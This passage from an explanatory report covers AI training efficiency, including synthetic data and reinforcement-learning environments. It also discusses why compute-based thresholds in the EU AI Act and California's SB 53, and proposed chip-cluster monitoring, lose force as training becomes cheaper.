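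Such methods use extra compute to make up for limited data, since ten models take ten times as much training as one. Distillation can then compress them into a single model that takes little compute to run, but only after all ten have been trained. A shortage of text could therefore increase demand for compute. If Liu and Gore are right that training steps limit pretraining more than text does, repeated passes over the same text would stay useful for longer, and those passes also take compute.

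Synthetic text works in a similar way. In one method Hashimoto describes, developers find pairs of related documents in the training data and train a model to write the second from the first. The model then writes new documents, and a fresh model trains on a mixture of these and the originals. In a run of 200 billion tokens, the mixture was 75 billion synthetic tokens and 10 billion real ones repeated 12.5 times. At a larger scale, with a model of 3 billion parameters, synthetic text gave about half the gain that fresh text gave in the same experiment, which is still substantial for text that contains no new observations of the world.

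#### Environments and experts

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, called environments. An environment is a task with a way to check the result, such as a faulty program and the tests it has to pass. Redwood Research believed in 2025 that a shortage of useful environments, rather than of chips, was limiting reinforcement learning. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

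Whether the cost of tasks falls depends on who builds them. If experts write each one by hand, spending will grow with the number of tasks. If models can write reliable tasks, a developer can replace much of that labor with compute. Redwood Research left open which was happening. In either case, developers still need data, and more of that need is for tasks and expert work that the public web doesn't contain.

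Better data efficiency could increase this spending. By the reasoning of Tucker and colleagues, a method that learns from fewer examples makes it worthwhile to train models for fields with only a few thousand good examples. A developer who enters many such fields may buy more data in total.

### Laws that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. Developers can calculate this compute before training starts, and for years it was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

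A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, the same ability will take 10^24. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was above the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, was well below it. The EU law partly accounts for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

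The law firm Orrick warned in 2025 that growing investment and better computers could push more and more models over California's compute threshold for frontier models. After Anthropic's disclosure, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) pointed out that some very capable models may fall below it. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer under the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology, but its models below the threshold don't count as frontier models.

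The department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions, according to California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level. That would offset about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold. Repeated cuts would also cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous, because the amount of compute once used only for frontier models becomes ordinary.

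Proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips have the same weakness. backslashN worries that a country or company could soon train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, matching its abilities would still take 10^26 operations, which is hard to hide.

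McCandlish wants governments to pay more attention to what models can do and to how much AI contributes to its own development. Tests of ability don't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But regulators can test a model only once it exists, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training begins.
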